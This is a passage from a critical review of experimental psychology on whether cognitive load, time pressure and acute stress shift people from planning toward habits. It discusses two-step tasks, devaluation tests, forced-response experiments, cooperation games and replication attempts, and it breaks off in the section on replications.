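### Planning less when planning is harder

A second task reduces the resources available for planning. *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2018) instead increased the resources that planning required. On simple rounds, players chose one of three spaceships, each of which always flew to a particular planet. On complex rounds, they first chose between two space stations, each of which led to a choice of two spaceships. Players could reach every planet on both kinds of round, so the possible rewards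 were the same.

Among 98 people, the average planning weight was 0.70 on simple rounds and 0.50 for the first choice on complex rounds (p < .001). The weight rose back to 0.71 once players had chosen a station and had only one step left to plan. Players also earned less on complex rounds, so planning less reduced their earnings.

To test whether the earlier players had been unable to plan through the extra step, the experimenters gave 102 new players ten seconds per choice instead of two and trained them until they could reach a named planet 15 times in a row. They also added occasional rounds in which one planet held a prize of 200 points, compared with the usual maximum of 9, and the others held nothing. Players found the way to the prize on 88% of the complex prize rounds. The planning weight still fell from 0.82 on simple rounds to 0.69 on complex ones, and it fell even among the 54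 players who made no mistakes on prize rounds (p < .05).

The same pattern appeared in two further experiments, whose payoffs gave planning no advantage on either kind of round. One also made players wait equally long for the reward on both. The weight fell from 0.61 to 0.47 in one experiment and from 0.61 to 0.50 in the other. Kool and colleagues conclude that people were at least partly unwilling, rather than unable, to plan.

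However, finding a route to a single prize is easier than playing an ordinary round, where the player also has to track three changing rewards and decide which planet is best. Perfect scores on the prize rounds show that people knew the map and could follow it when a correct answer was worth a lot, but not that they could do the full calculation as reliably on every round. The experiments also changed the problem rather than adding a second task, so they support only by analogy the idea that load makes people less willing to plan.

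### When load speeds up slow learning

The experiments described so far compare caching with planning. The psychologist Anne Collins and her colleagues study a simpler task that requires no planning. People see one picture at a time and learn by trial and error which of three keys goes with it. Load depends on how many pictures they must learn in a block.

Collins and colleagues propose that two processes contribute to this learning. Working memory can store the right key after a single success, but it holds only a few items and loses them after a delay. Reinforcement learning changes a stored value only a little after each outcome, but it has no such limit on the number of items. People rely mostly on working memory when there are two or three pictures. With six, they have to rely more on reinforcement learning, and they learn more slowly overall.

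The two processes also interact. If working memory already expects a correct answer, the reward is less of a surprise, so the stored value changes less. Let m be the share of the expectation that comes from working memory, and W the reward that working memory predicts. The prediction error is then

error = r − [m × W + (1 − m) × Q]

In this example, the reward is 1, the stored value Q is 0.2, the working memory prediction W is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. With few pictures, the weight m on working memory might be 0.8. The person then expects 0.84, the error is 0.16, and Q rises by 0.016. With many pictures, m might be 0.2, so the person expects 0.36, the error is 0.64, and Q rises by 0.064. Each success adds four times as much to the stored value under the higher load, even though successes come less often at first.

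This leads to the unusual prediction that people should learn more slowly under high load but remember better later. Rac-Lubashevsky, Cremer and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Neural Index of Reinforcement Learning Predicts Improved Stimulus–Response Retention under High Working Memory Load*. They varied the number of associations people had to learn at once, recorded electrical activity from the scalp, and later gave two surprise memory tests. People learned more slowly under higher load but retained more of what they had learned. Signals of reinforcement learning in the recordings were also stronger under higher load, and stronger signals predicted better retention. Putting some participants under stress had only a limited effect on this trade-off between quick learning and lasting memory.

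*The neurocognitive role of working memory load* reports that load slowed learning. In brain scans, load also strengthened the response to reward prediction errors in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, and weakened the connection between the striatum and parts of the prefrontal cortex while people were predicting rewards.

These findings are the best evidence that load can strengthen stored values, but the strengthening happens during learning and shows up afterwards. A person who learns a response under load may rely on it more a week later, but this does not imply that load strengthens responses learned earlier. Researchers also disagree about what the slow process stores. Collins argued in 2025 that it may be a habit-like link to a response rather than a value.

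The account also allows another reading of the two-step results. In the experiment by Economides and colleagues, the digits lowered w in untrained players, slowed learning from the latest reward and made choices more random. After two days of practice without load, the digits no longer lowered w, but they still had the other two effects. Forgetting recent outcomes could slow learning without changing planning. A second task may therefore act partly by making people forget what just happened, and practice at planning does not protect against that.

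### Is planning weaker, or are cached values stronger?

A change in w could reflect weaker planning or stronger cached values, so Economides and colleagues also estimated the two influences separately, using outcomes from the previous three rounds. On the first day, load reduced the influence of planning (p = .017 for the most recent round). The influence of cached values did not rise. They could not detect it on loaded rounds, although it was not reliably lower than on unloaded ones. Choices also became more random, which again points to weaker planning rather than stronger cached values.

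In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load*, load also did not strengthen another automatic influence, people's tendency to act when they might win and hold back when they might lose. Choices again became more random under load.

A devaluation experiment shows that a second task can make people act on habit more often without making the habit stronger. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022) gave half their participants a memory load only during the final test. As predicted, those participants more often failed to hold back a trained response when its outcome had lost its value. Both groups had learned the responses without the load, so differences in training cannot explain the result. The simplest explanation is that the memory task made it harder to stop a response they had already learned.

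By contrast, Gershman and colleagues detected no effect of load at the time of choice. But the tests make different demands, because stopping a practised response requires control at that moment, while picking B over A may only require a value that the person has already updated.

There is therefore good evidence that load reduces the contribution of planning, at least in people who are new to a task. It is less clear whether they cannot plan or choose not to. The space station results suggest that people give up some planning they are capable of, and the slower learning and more random choices suggest that load also damages the information they plan with. Paying people more on loaded rounds would help to separate these two effects. These experiments offer almost no support for the claim that load gives existing cached values more influence at the moment of choice.

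## What happens when people must choose fast?

Experimenters can measure more finely with a deadline than with a second task, because they can vary the available time in small steps and see which response is ready at each moment.

### Forcing a response at a fixed moment

People told to hurry still choose when to respond, so the fastest answers may come from the people, or the rounds, for which the answer was easiest. The *forced-response method* avoids this problem by fixing the moment of response and varying the time available to prepare it. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues, 2019), people heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol showing which key to press appeared at a random point in the 1,200 milliseconds before that tone.

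This is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people had to learn new keys after short or long practice. Its 22 participants learned which of four keys went with each of four unfamiliar letters. They all completed two conditions, with different letters in each. In one, they practiced for 4,000 rounds over four days, and in the other, only until they knew the pairs. After each practice period, the experimenters switched two of the letters' correct keys with each other.

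With no time limit, long practice seemed to have left no habit. People took about 44 rounds to reach the required five correct responses in a row for every letter if they had practiced for four days, and 40 if they had practiced minimally (p = .53).

The forced-response rounds gave a different result. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, people were guessing, and pressed each key about a quarter of the time. With roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, people who had practised for four days pressed the old key more often than chance. With more time, they mostly pressed the new key. After minimal practice, old responses did not rise above chance in this way.

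The experimenters estimated the shortest time in which each person could respond accurately. Four days of practice raised the rate of old-key errors by 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 30) in the 300 milliseconds after that point, and by 7 points in the next 300 milliseconds. A small difference remained even when people had 900 to 1,200 milliseconds.

General familiarity with the task cannot explain the errors. Half the people in the minimal-practice condition had already spent four days practising with other letters, and they showed no sign of habit with the new ones. Several later studies have reproduced the main result, according to Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*

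### Why an unhurried test can miss a habit

Hardwick and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing between preparing a response and starting it. Seeing a familiar letter quickly prepares the old key press. The new key press takes longer to work out, but it replaces the old one once it is ready. People press whichever key they have prepared when they respond, so someone who waits a little longer does not show the habit.

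Let A be the probability that the old response is ready by a given time, and B the probability that the new one is. Leaving out occasional lapses, the chance of pressing the old key is

P(old) = A × (1 − B) + ¼ × (1 − A) × (1 − B)

The first term covers rounds in which only the old response is ready. The second covers rounds in which neither is ready and the person guesses among four keys. As an invented example, suppose the old response takes 400 milliseconds to prepare on average and the new one takes 550, with standard deviations of 100 and 150. The model then gives:

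| Time to prepare | Presses old key | Presses new key |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 26% | 25% |
| 500 ms | 56% | 39% |
| 700 ms | 16% | 84% |
| 900 ms | 1% | 99% |

The model also implies that practice can make a habit appear more often without making it harder to overcome. If the old response became ready 50 milliseconds sooner, the chance of pressing the old key at 400 milliseconds would rise from 53% to 65%, even though the new response would take no longer than before.

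A second experiment supports this. Fourteen new people practised for 20,000 rounds over 20 days. When they had to respond quickly, they made the old response about 10 percentage points more often than people with four days of practice, in the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible. The two groups did not differ reliably in how long they needed to prepare the new response. The faster preparation of the old response was enough to predict the increase in errors.

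These people also made more old-key errors when they had no time limit, and needed 76 rounds to learn the new pairs. They seem to have kept responding as fast as they had in training, which gave the old response more chances to appear. Whether a test with no time limit reveals a habit can therefore depend on how quickly people choose to respond. Slow responses may have hidden habits in some of the studies that tried and failed to produce them in people through long practice.

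It is less clear whether habits vary in strength. A model in which the old response is either always or never prepared fitted the data well, but Hardwick and colleagues found it hard to distinguish from one in which the response is prepared only some of the time. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people performed practised action sequences with a limit of 600 milliseconds per response, and models in which the habit grew with repetition fitted better. At least half the participants also adjusted the habit's influence according to whether it agreed with their current goal, so practice did not fully control their responses even under this limit.

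### The extra time needed to switch

If a practised response is ready first, it should delay a correct response that has to replace it. In the experiment with letters, people with four days of practice needed about 155 milliseconds longer to prepare the correct key for a swapped letter than for an unchanged one. After minimal practice, the difference was 33 milliseconds and not reliable.

Luque and colleagues (2020) made this delay their main measure of habit. In their task, players give cookies to one of two aliens in exchange for diamonds worth 5, 10 or 100 points. The cookie and the alien determine which diamond they receive. The experimenters then make one type of diamond worthless, so players sometimes have to choose the other alien. The *switch cost* is how much longer a correct response takes when the usual diamond has lost its value than when it hasn't. *Characterizing Human Habits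 in the Lab* later used the same task with four days of training.

*The evaluation of devaluation* reports that Luque and colleagues found larger switch costs after more training, but only under time pressure. The increase with training is important because, although everyone needs some time to remember that a diamond is now worthless, it is not obvious why more practice would lengthen that time unless it made the old response harder to replace or left the player less used to thinking about the diamonds.

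*The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* found a similar pattern. People responded faster and more accurately to heavily practised cues during training, but they lost more speed and accuracy on those cues when they had to switch responses.

Switch costs and old-key errors may measure different things. According to Rafei and colleagues, Martínez-López and colleagues measured both in the same people and found no correlation between them. People who are slow to replace an old response are therefore not necessarily more likely to make it by mistake.

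### Deadlines and planning several steps ahead

These tasks require little planning. Keramati and colleagues studied longer sequences using the three-stage game described earlier. People who had 700 milliseconds per choice planned fewer steps ahead at the first stage than people who had 2 seconds.

At the second stage, only one step remained, so players could either plan it or use a cached value. The estimated weight on cached values was 0.37 in the 2-second group and 0.59 in the 700-millisecond group, although it varied widely between people. Within each group, people who planned less deeply at the first stage also relied more on cached values at the second.

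The first-stage choices suggest that hurried players looked one step ahead and relied on stored values for the middle states. Rewards appeared only at the end of the game, so a player who looked one step ahead and ignored everything beyond it would have had no reason to prefer either first choice. The hurried players did have preferences, and these fitted one-step planning.

A simpler analysis of how often people repeated their first choice gave weaker support. One-step planning had more influence in the hurried group after a rewarded round (p = .034), but the groups did not differ after an unrewarded round (p = .9). Signs of full planning were weaker in the hurried group after both kinds of round.

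Time pressure can also encourage planning if a bad move wastes time. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people moved through a network to collect gems. They had an incentive to be quick, and backtracking took extra time. They behaved like programs that planned deeply, and the researchers suggest that the incentive and the time lost to backtracking may have encouraged people to plan ahead. The experiment did not compare different deadlines, so it cannot show how much a shorter deadline would have reduced planning. Time spent planning can save time later when people are rewarded for finishing the whole problem sooner, but not when each choice has its own time limit, as in the three-stage game.

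A short deadline should make less difference in a familiar situation. In the model of Sezener and colleagues, planning gradually becomes shallower as cached values become more accurate, so people in a familiar situation would not have planned far ahead anyway.

### Does haste reveal a stored preference for cooperation?

Some psychologists argue that people who decide quickly fall back on social tendencies learned in everyday life. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) reported ten studies of economic games in which faster decisions were more cooperative. They suggest that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so many learn it as a default. In an anonymous game played only once, people who think it through see that selfishness earns more. In reinforcement learning terms, cooperation would have a high cached value that planning overrides.

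One of the studies used a game for four people, each of whom received $4. They could keep the money or put some or all of it in a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally, so each dollar contributed returned only 50 cents to the person who gave it. If everyone contributed everything, each would have $8. If one person kept everything while the others contributed everything, that person would have $10 and the others $6. The experimenters told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds.

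Among people who followed the instructions, those under time pressure contributed 15.31 percentage points more of their money. But this comparison excluded about half the people under time pressure, because they had missed the deadline. Including everyone reduced the difference to 8.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.84 to 19.00).

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this study in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Rand advised on the design, and the laboratories registered their plans in advance. Across all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.37 points less (95% confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). Among participants who followed the instructions, those under time pressure contributed 10.37 points more.

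| People included | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only those who followed the time instructions | +15.31 points | +10.37 points |

Excluding people who didn't follow the timing instructions can produce the large difference in the second row even if the deadline has no effect. In the replication, 65.9% of people under time pressure took too long, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon. Suppose that a third of people naturally decide fast and contribute 75% of their money, and the rest decide slowly and contribute 60%. Excluding everyone who misses the deadline leaves only the fast deciders in the hurried group, so its average is 75%. The group told to wait keeps both kinds of people and averages 65%, which is 10 points lower even though the deadline changed nobody's decision.

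A supporter of the original claim could reply that the test was weak because most people missed the deadline. But the instructions did speed people up. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, hurried players took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, and the others took between 22 and 34. The instructions also raised the share of people who decided within 10 seconds from 7.5% to 34.1%, about 27 percentage points. If deciding that fast increased contributions by 10 points, and the instructions had no other effect, the average contribution should have risen by about 2.7 points, which is above the top of the confidence interval. An effect of up to about 7 points among the people whom the deadline sped up would still fit the data.

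The result also did not depend on people who already knew such games or did not understand this one. The difference was −2.19 points without people who had experience of similar studies, and −0.64 without those who failed questions about the rules. Bouwmeester and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Rand, in which time pressure raised cooperation by 1.3 points among all participants and by 4.3 points among only those who met the time limits.

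*Is intuition really cooperative?*, however, reports an experiment that found more cooperation under time pressure. The experiment was designed to make people meet the deadline and to check that they understood the game. The researchers believed this was the first such result from a group independent of the original one. By their count, 12 earlier studies by independent groups had found no positive effect.

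Ten seconds may also be too long to isolate an automatic response, since most old-key errors disappear within one second. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* makes a similar objection and adds that people in the usual design can think for as long as they like while reading the instructions. When the experimenters put the instructions and the decision on the same screen and imposed a much stricter time limit, cooperation fell. We would expect the opposite if people cooperated by default, although those who read the rules in a hurry may have understood them less well.

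An easier deadline reduces the need to exclude people who miss it, but it may not make people decide faster. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, 92% of the hurried players never exceeded a five-second limit when deciding whether to cooperate. But players with unlimited time took a median of only 3.6 seconds, so the limit may have had little effect on many people.

Even if time pressure reliably changed how generous people were, that would not show that haste had revealed a stored value. Hurried people may choose differently because they know less about the options, even if they evaluate what they do know in the usual way. In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, people could look up information before deciding in two games about sharing money. In one game, time pressure cut the average decision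 time from about 2.2 seconds to 1.1 and the average number of lookups from 2.17 to 1.39.

### Stored responses and stored values

A direct link from a letter to a key is enough to explain why people in the letter experiment pressed the old key, without any cached value. Every correct key press had the same result, and the swap changed which key was correct but not what a correct response was worth.

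Rafei and colleagues tested whether haste also makes people pursue outcomes they no longer want. They gave two groups the same training, which lasted 1,440 rounds over six days. In each round, people saw one of four buildings and chose a telephone or a bicycle. The correct choice earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape. After training, they reversed the correct choice for two of the buildings in one group of 28 people. In the other group, of 29, they declared one type of picture unwanted, so the correct action was not to respond to the buildings that led to it. Both groups then had between 200 and 1,400 milliseconds to prepare each response.

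After the reversal, people given 200 to 500 milliseconds to prepare were right 89% of the time for unchanged buildings but only 64% of the time for reversed ones. The rate of old responses fell by 28 percentage points from the shortest preparation times to the longest.

In the other group, people correctly held back about 83% of the time even at the shortest preparation times, and more time did not reliably improve this. But when hurried, they also failed to respond to many buildings whose pictures they still wanted, so a general reluctance to respond may have hidden some habits. The researchers therefore calculated an index that accounts for this reluctance. It is 0 for someone who always responds correctly and, in the devaluation test, 1 for someone who responds equally often for wanted and unwanted pictures. From the shortest to the longest preparation time, the index fell from 0.38 to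 0.32 in the devaluation test and from 0.50 to 0.10 in the reversal test.

The two tests differ in more than whether an outcome lost its value. One required people to switch responses and the other required them to withhold a response, which may be easier. The experimenters also devalued the outcome only by instruction, and two people appeared to do the opposite of what they were told. People's knowledge of which building led to which picture fell from 93% to 79% during training, although the experimenters refreshed it before the test. Some apparent habits may therefore have been mistakes about the outcome. Requiring people to switch responses in both tests would make the comparison fairer.

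The second-stage choices in the three-stage game are better evidence that haste increases reliance on cached values. The key that selected each picture varied from round to round, so players could not repeat a choice just by repeating a movement. The cached values in the model also changed with each reward. But only 30 people were tested, and a larger share for cached values could simply mean that planning weakened.

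The case for stored responses is much stronger, but it applies when people have practised a particular response to a particular cue. Most players of the cooperation game had never used a slider to divide money with three strangers, which may be one reason hurrying them did not produce a consistent response.

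## Does acute stress make people more habitual?

Experimenters can set a deadline to the millisecond, but they can only provoke stress indirectly and then check that it occurred. The body's stress response also changes over the next hour, so results may depend on how long after the stressful event people do the task.

### How experimenters cause stress

Most of the experiments in this section use one of two procedures. In the *socially evaluated cold pressor test*, people hold a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watches and films them. The control group uses warm water, with nobody watching. In the *Trier Social Stress Test*, people spend five minutes of a mock job interview explaining why they are ideal for the job, then five minutes doing mental arithmetic, such as counting down from 2,043 in steps of 17 and starting again after every mistake. Two unfriendly interviewers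 in white coats watch while a camera records. People in the control group talk about a topic of their choice and do easy sums.

Within seconds, nerve signals cause the release of adrenaline and noradrenaline, which briefly raise heart rate and blood pressure. In *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans* (Schwabe and Wolf, 2009), average systolic blood pressure was 119 before the ice water, 133 during it and 115 afterwards. A slower chain of signals from the brain to the adrenal glands releases the hormone cortisol, which peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after the ice-water test. Experimenters often wait about 20 minutes before starting the task so that cortisol is high while people learn or choose.

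### Two foods, one of them eaten until full

Schwabe and Wolf put about half of 80 students through the ice-water test, and training began 20 minutes later. On each round, students clicked on one of two symbols and sometimes received a millilitre of liquid through a tube. In one kind of round, the better symbol brought chocolate milk half the time and peppermint tea a fifth of the time, while the other symbol brought only tea, a fifth of the time. Another kind of round worked the same way, with orange juice in place of chocolate milk. After 75 rounds of each kind, the students ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more. They then returned to the symbols, which no longer brought chocolate milk or juice.

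Both symbols brought tea equally often, so for a planner the difference in value between them is

0.5 × V(reward)

where V is what the chocolate milk or juice is worth now. If V falls to 0, a planner has no preference. If the drink has become unpleasant, V is negative and a planner prefers the symbol that brings only tea. A cached preference stays at half of the drink's old value.

Unstressed students behaved like planners in the first 15 test rounds for the food they had just eaten, choosing the tea-only symbol more often while still preferring the better symbol for the other food. Stressed students kept choosing the better symbol for both. The groups differed by roughly one standard deviation in how much their choices changed (p < .001). Both groups had improved at the same rate during training, and their liking for the food they had eaten fell by similar amounts.

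However, only 28% of the stressed students could say afterwards which symbols brought which drinks, compared with 58% of the others (p = .017). Someone who does not know which symbol brings orange juice cannot use a dislike of orange juice to choose between symbols, even if they are able to plan. Stress may therefore have prevented the students from learning what planning requires, rather than changing how they chose. Stressed students also kept favouring the symbol for the food they still wanted, even after more than 30 rounds without receiving it. This could be another sign of habit, or they could have been slow to learn that the rewards had stopped.

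*Socially evaluated cold pressor stress after instrumental learning favors habits* (Schwabe and Wolf, 2010) used the same task but applied the stress after training and eating, 25 minutes before the test, to separate its effect on choosing from its effect on learning. The analysis included 51 of the 68 students recruited. Again, unstressed students chose the devalued symbol less than before (p < .001) and stressed students did not (p = .61). This time the two groups knew equally well which symbols led to which drinks, so poorer knowledge cannot explain the result. The effect was also shorter, disappearing after the first 15 rounds of each kind.

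Schwabe and Wolf suggest that stress before the test mainly makes it harder to suppress a learned response, while stress before training may also interfere with learning what each action leads to. The two timings were tested in separate experiments, so the apparent difference in strength is only suggestive.

Among the stressed students in the later experiment, those whose cortisol rose more chose the devalued symbol more often (r = 0.57). With only 28 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.78. The correlation also doesn't show that cortisol caused the behaviour. Schwabe and Wolf acknowledge that the ice-water test probably changed people's mood and added to their cognitive load, and may have distracted them from the task. A student who is still thinking about the unfriendly stranger with the camera has less working memory available for the symbols, whatever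 their cortisol level, so some of the effect of stress may be due to cognitive load.

The analysis of each experiment left out a quarter of the people recruited, mostly because they disliked one of the foods. The analysis of the earlier experiment also left out seven people who had not learned the task, five of whom had been under stress.

### Stress in the two-step task

The food experiments cannot distinguish weaker planning from stronger cached values, because either would keep people choosing a devalued symbol. The two-step task lets researchers estimate the two influences separately. Otto, Raio and colleagues (2013) used it with 56 people and found that those with larger cortisol responses to stress planned less, but reliance on cached values did not vary with cortisol. High working memory capacity protected people's planning.

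A shortage of planning capacity would produce this pattern. But Park, Lee and Chey (2017) point out in *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome* that Otto and colleagues did not show an effect of stress itself on choices. Experimenters can randomly assign people to ice water or warm water, but not to a large or small cortisol response. People who respond strongly may differ from others in ways that also affect planning.

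Radenbach and colleagues (2015) found that acute stress reduced planning only in people who had already experienced a lot of stress in their lives, according to *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact* (Friedel, Sebold and colleagues, 2017).

Park and colleagues changed the game so that the best first choice reversed every 40 rounds. Half of the 52 people they analysed had done the ice-water test 10 minutes before playing. Stressed players earned less (p = .015) and chose the better first option less often (p = .006). They also showed less of the usual sign of planning (p = .004), which is that choices depend on whether a reward followed a common or a rare transition. The groups did not differ in their overall tendency to repeat rewarded choices, the sign of caching (p = .81).

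These raw choices suggest that stress weakened planning. Park and colleagues reached a different conclusion by fitting a model in which the value of the chosen option changes after each round according to

V ← γV + Δ

Here γ is the share of the old value that is kept, and Δ is the change due to the latest outcome. The model estimates Δ separately for planning and caching, and for rewarded and unrewarded rounds. The caching change always applies to the chosen option. The planning change applies to the chosen option after a common transition and to the other option after a rare one.

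Stress reliably altered two of the five estimates. The median γ was 0.47 in the control group and 0.73 in the stressed group, so stressed players held on to old values longer and learned more slowly. The median cached change after an unrewarded round was 0.48 in the control group and 0.02 in the stressed group. Unstressed players thus tended to repeat a choice even when it had just failed, but stressed players did not. Model-free learning should move people away from choices that fail, so Park and colleagues conclude that stress strengthened it, but only after bad outcomes.

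That conclusion is open to doubt. An estimate of 0.02 is not reliably different from zero, so stressed players were not actively avoiding choices that had failed. The planning estimates also shrank toward zero, from a median of 0.33 to −0.04 after rewards and from −0.14 to −0.01 after unrewarded rounds. These estimates did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 26 people in each group this is weak evidence that planning was intact, especially since the raw choices indicate that it was not.

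The two reliable changes also partly cancel each other out. If we treat the median estimates as one person's, the value of an option worth 1 falls after an unrewarded common transition to 0.81 for an unstressed player (0.47 + 0.48 − 0.14) and 0.74 for a stressed one (0.73 + 0.02 − 0.01).

The change after unrewarded rounds doesn't look much like a habit either. In the food experiments, stressed people persisted with an action after its outcome had lost its value. Here, they were less inclined to repeat an action that had failed, and the proposed explanation is that stress strengthened caching. Both results count as a shift away from planning, even though stress had opposite effects on repetition.

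In *Stress reduces both model-based and model-free neural computations during flexible learning*, Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2021) used a similar game with reversals, this time played in a brain scanner after a mock interview. The 58 people they analysed knew that the best option would change several times and that they should adapt. Stressed players adapted less. According to the fitted model, stress specifically weakened the influence of learned values on the next choice. Stressed players also had less activity in part of the prefrontal cortex during model-free computations and in the rear part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, during model-based ones.

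If stress weakens the influence of planned and cached values equally, choices become more random but the planning weight w stays the same. For example, halving a planned influence of 2 and a cached influence of 3 leaves w at 0.40. The person plans less effectively but has not shifted toward cached values. Equal weakening cannot explain the food experiments, because the stressed students had clear preferences, including for a food they no longer wanted.

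### Measuring outcomes and responses in brain activity

In *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning*, Meier, Staresina and colleagues (2022) investigated whether stress weakens thoughts about outcomes or strengthens learned responses. They looked for signs of each in electrical activity recorded from the scalp, analysing data from 58 people, 30 of whom had been through a mock interview.

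The players traded with aliens. On each round they saw one of two patterns and chose whether to offer it to a red or a blue alien. The right alien gave them a card showing either an object or a scene. One kind of card was worth 100 points and the other 20, and each successful trade took 5 points from the player. In some blocks near the beginning, middle and end of the game, one kind of card was worth nothing. When a trade would have earned that card, the best choice was to offer the pattern to the wrong alien, which refused the trade, so the player kept the 5 points.

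Stress made no detectable difference the first two times the more valuable card became worthless. The third time, near the end of the game, stressed players made the worthless trade more often than the control group (p = .036 after correction for multiple tests). Stress did not have this effect when the less valuable card became worthless. The stressed players still knew what the cards were worth. In occasional rounds where players could take either card for free, both groups strongly preferred the one that still had value.

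To interpret the recordings, the researchers used a separate memory task to train a computer program to recognise the brain activity that went with each kind of picture. The program could tell the two aliens apart 72% of the time and objects from scenes 66% of the time; chance was 50% for both. They then applied it to activity recorded during ordinary trading, while players were looking at the pattern and before the aliens appeared.

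By the last quarter of the ordinary rounds, the program was worse at identifying the upcoming card from stressed players' brain activity than from the control group's (p = .012), but better at identifying the alien they were about to choose (p = .032). Players tended to make more worthless trades the more their outcome signal weakened over the game (a correlation of 0.48) and the more their response signal strengthened (0.32). These two changes were not correlated with each other, although the evidence for their independence was only moderate.

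Meier and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that stress both impairs the processing of outcomes and strengthens links from stimulus to response. The evidence for impaired outcome processing is more direct, because planning requires anticipating the outcome. The stronger response signal is ambiguous, as Meier and colleagues acknowledge, because a planner also has to think of an action before choosing it. The aliens swapped sides at random, so the signal could not have reflected preparation of a particular hand movement. It could reflect a learned link from the pattern to an alien or a clearer intention, but it would not measure a cached value in either case.

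The outcome analysis also had a small sample of 41 people, and the effect appeared late in the game, after cortisol had returned to normal. The delay does not rule out cortisol as the cause, because cortisol can change gene activity, with effects that begin after its level has fallen. But if the effect depends on practice as well as stress, an experiment with less training could miss it.

Individual players tended either to avoid the worthless trade or to make it almost every time. Stress therefore greatly changed some people's behaviour and left others as they were, rather than making everyone slightly more habitual.

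### One effect, many moderators

Two further devaluation experiments looked for *moderators*, the characteristics and conditions that make an effect larger or smaller. Smeets, van Ruitenbeek and colleagues (2019) found that people whose cortisol rose under stress responded more habitually. Quaedflieg and colleagues (2019) tested 112 people and found that stress reduced goal-directed behaviour in those with low working memory capacity.

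| Study | Design and sample | Result under stress | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwabe and Wolf, 2009 | Food devaluation, stress before learning, 60 people | Kept choosing the devalued option | No moderator needed |
| Schwabe and Wolf, 2010 | Food devaluation, stress before the test, 51 people | Kept choosing the devalued option | Stronger with a larger cortisol rise |
| Otto and colleagues, 2013 | Two-step task, 56 people | Less planning in some people | Cortisol rise, working memory |
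| Radenbach and colleagues, 2015 | Two-step task, acute and chronic stress | Less planning in some people | High chronic stress |
| Park and colleagues, 2017 | Two-step task with reversals, 52 people | Stronger caching, slower learning | Caching changed only after unrewarded rounds |
| Smeets and colleagues, 2019 | Devaluation | More habitual in some people | Cortisol rise |
| Quaedflieg and colleagues, 2019 | Devaluation, 112 people | Less goal-directed in some people | Low working memory |
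| Cremer and colleagues, 2021 | Two-step task with reversals, 58 people | Weaker use of learned values | Main result not limited to a subgroup |
| Meier and colleagues, 2022 | Card trading with devaluation, 58 people | More worthless trades | Late in training, high-value card only |

Some of these moderators may reflect different parts of one process. If stress uses up planning capacity, it should impair planning most in people who have little capacity to spare, such as those with low working memory. The size of the cortisol rise may indicate how strongly the stressor affected someone, and chronic stress might reduce a person's capacity before the acute stressor begins.

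The restriction to unrewarded rounds, or to the more valuable card, is harder to fit into this explanation. The evidence for the role of spare capacity is also inconsistent. Friedel and colleagues gave 95 people the two-step task and a questionnaire about stressful events over the past year, which scores a spouse's death at 100 points and a minor offence at 11. Among people who worked slowly on a test of matching symbols to digits, those with more life stress planned less and relied more on cached values. Among fast workers, those with more life stress planned more. But working memory made no detectable difference, although it had protected planning in the experiment by Otto and colleagues. Scores on three other tests of verbal knowledge and mental flexibility made no detectable difference either. Because the stress had accumulated over months rather than being produced in a laboratory, this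 result is only indirect evidence about acute stress.

Chance could explain some of the variety. A researcher who tests five unrelated moderators, none of which matters, has a 23% chance of finding at least one with p < .05. Friedel and colleagues had named processing speed as their main hypothesis, which reduces this concern. But their two interactions were only modestly significant (p = .022 and p = .04), and were not significant when they divided people into high-stress and low-stress groups.

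Small samples make this worse, because detecting a moderator takes many more people than detecting an average effect. Suppose stress reduces planning in only half the population, by 0.7 standard deviations, the effect size that Cremer and colleagues planned their experiment to detect. An experiment that compares the effect of stress in the two halves would find a significant difference about 27% of the time with 60 people and 46% of the time with 112. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 256 people. Most of these experiments were therefore too small to identify a moderator reliably, and failing to find another team's moderator would be weak evidence against it.

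The original food experiments found a difference of about one standard deviation between whole groups, so they did not need a moderator. If stress reduced planning by that much in general, an experiment with 56 people would detect the average effect 96% of the time, without dividing people by cortisol or working memory. The two-step task may measure planning less precisely, which would make the effect look smaller. *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (Smeets, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) calls the results of the later studies equivocal and also notes that they used different tasks or stressors from the original ones. Even so, the reliance on moderators suggests that the average effect is smaller than the original experiments implied or depends heavily on the task. There is better evidence that stress can make some people less goal-directed than that it makes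 people in general more habitual.

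## Do the findings replicate, and do the tasks measure habit?

The largest effects of stress on habit came from two experiments with chocolate milk and orange juice, in which stressed students kept choosing a drink after eating their fill of the matching food. Smeets and colleagues repeated both experiments as closely as they could, using the original materials from Schwabe and registering their plans in advance. Their analyses included 80 people for the version with stress before learning, up from 60 in the original, and 95 for the version with stress after learning and eating, up from 51.

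### Unstressed people who ignored devaluation

The ice water raised blood pressure and cortisol as intended, and people learned the task. In the first replication, about four in five people in each group could say afterwards which symbols brought which drinks. But in the final test, neither the stressed nor the unstressed group treated the food they had just eaten differently from the other food.

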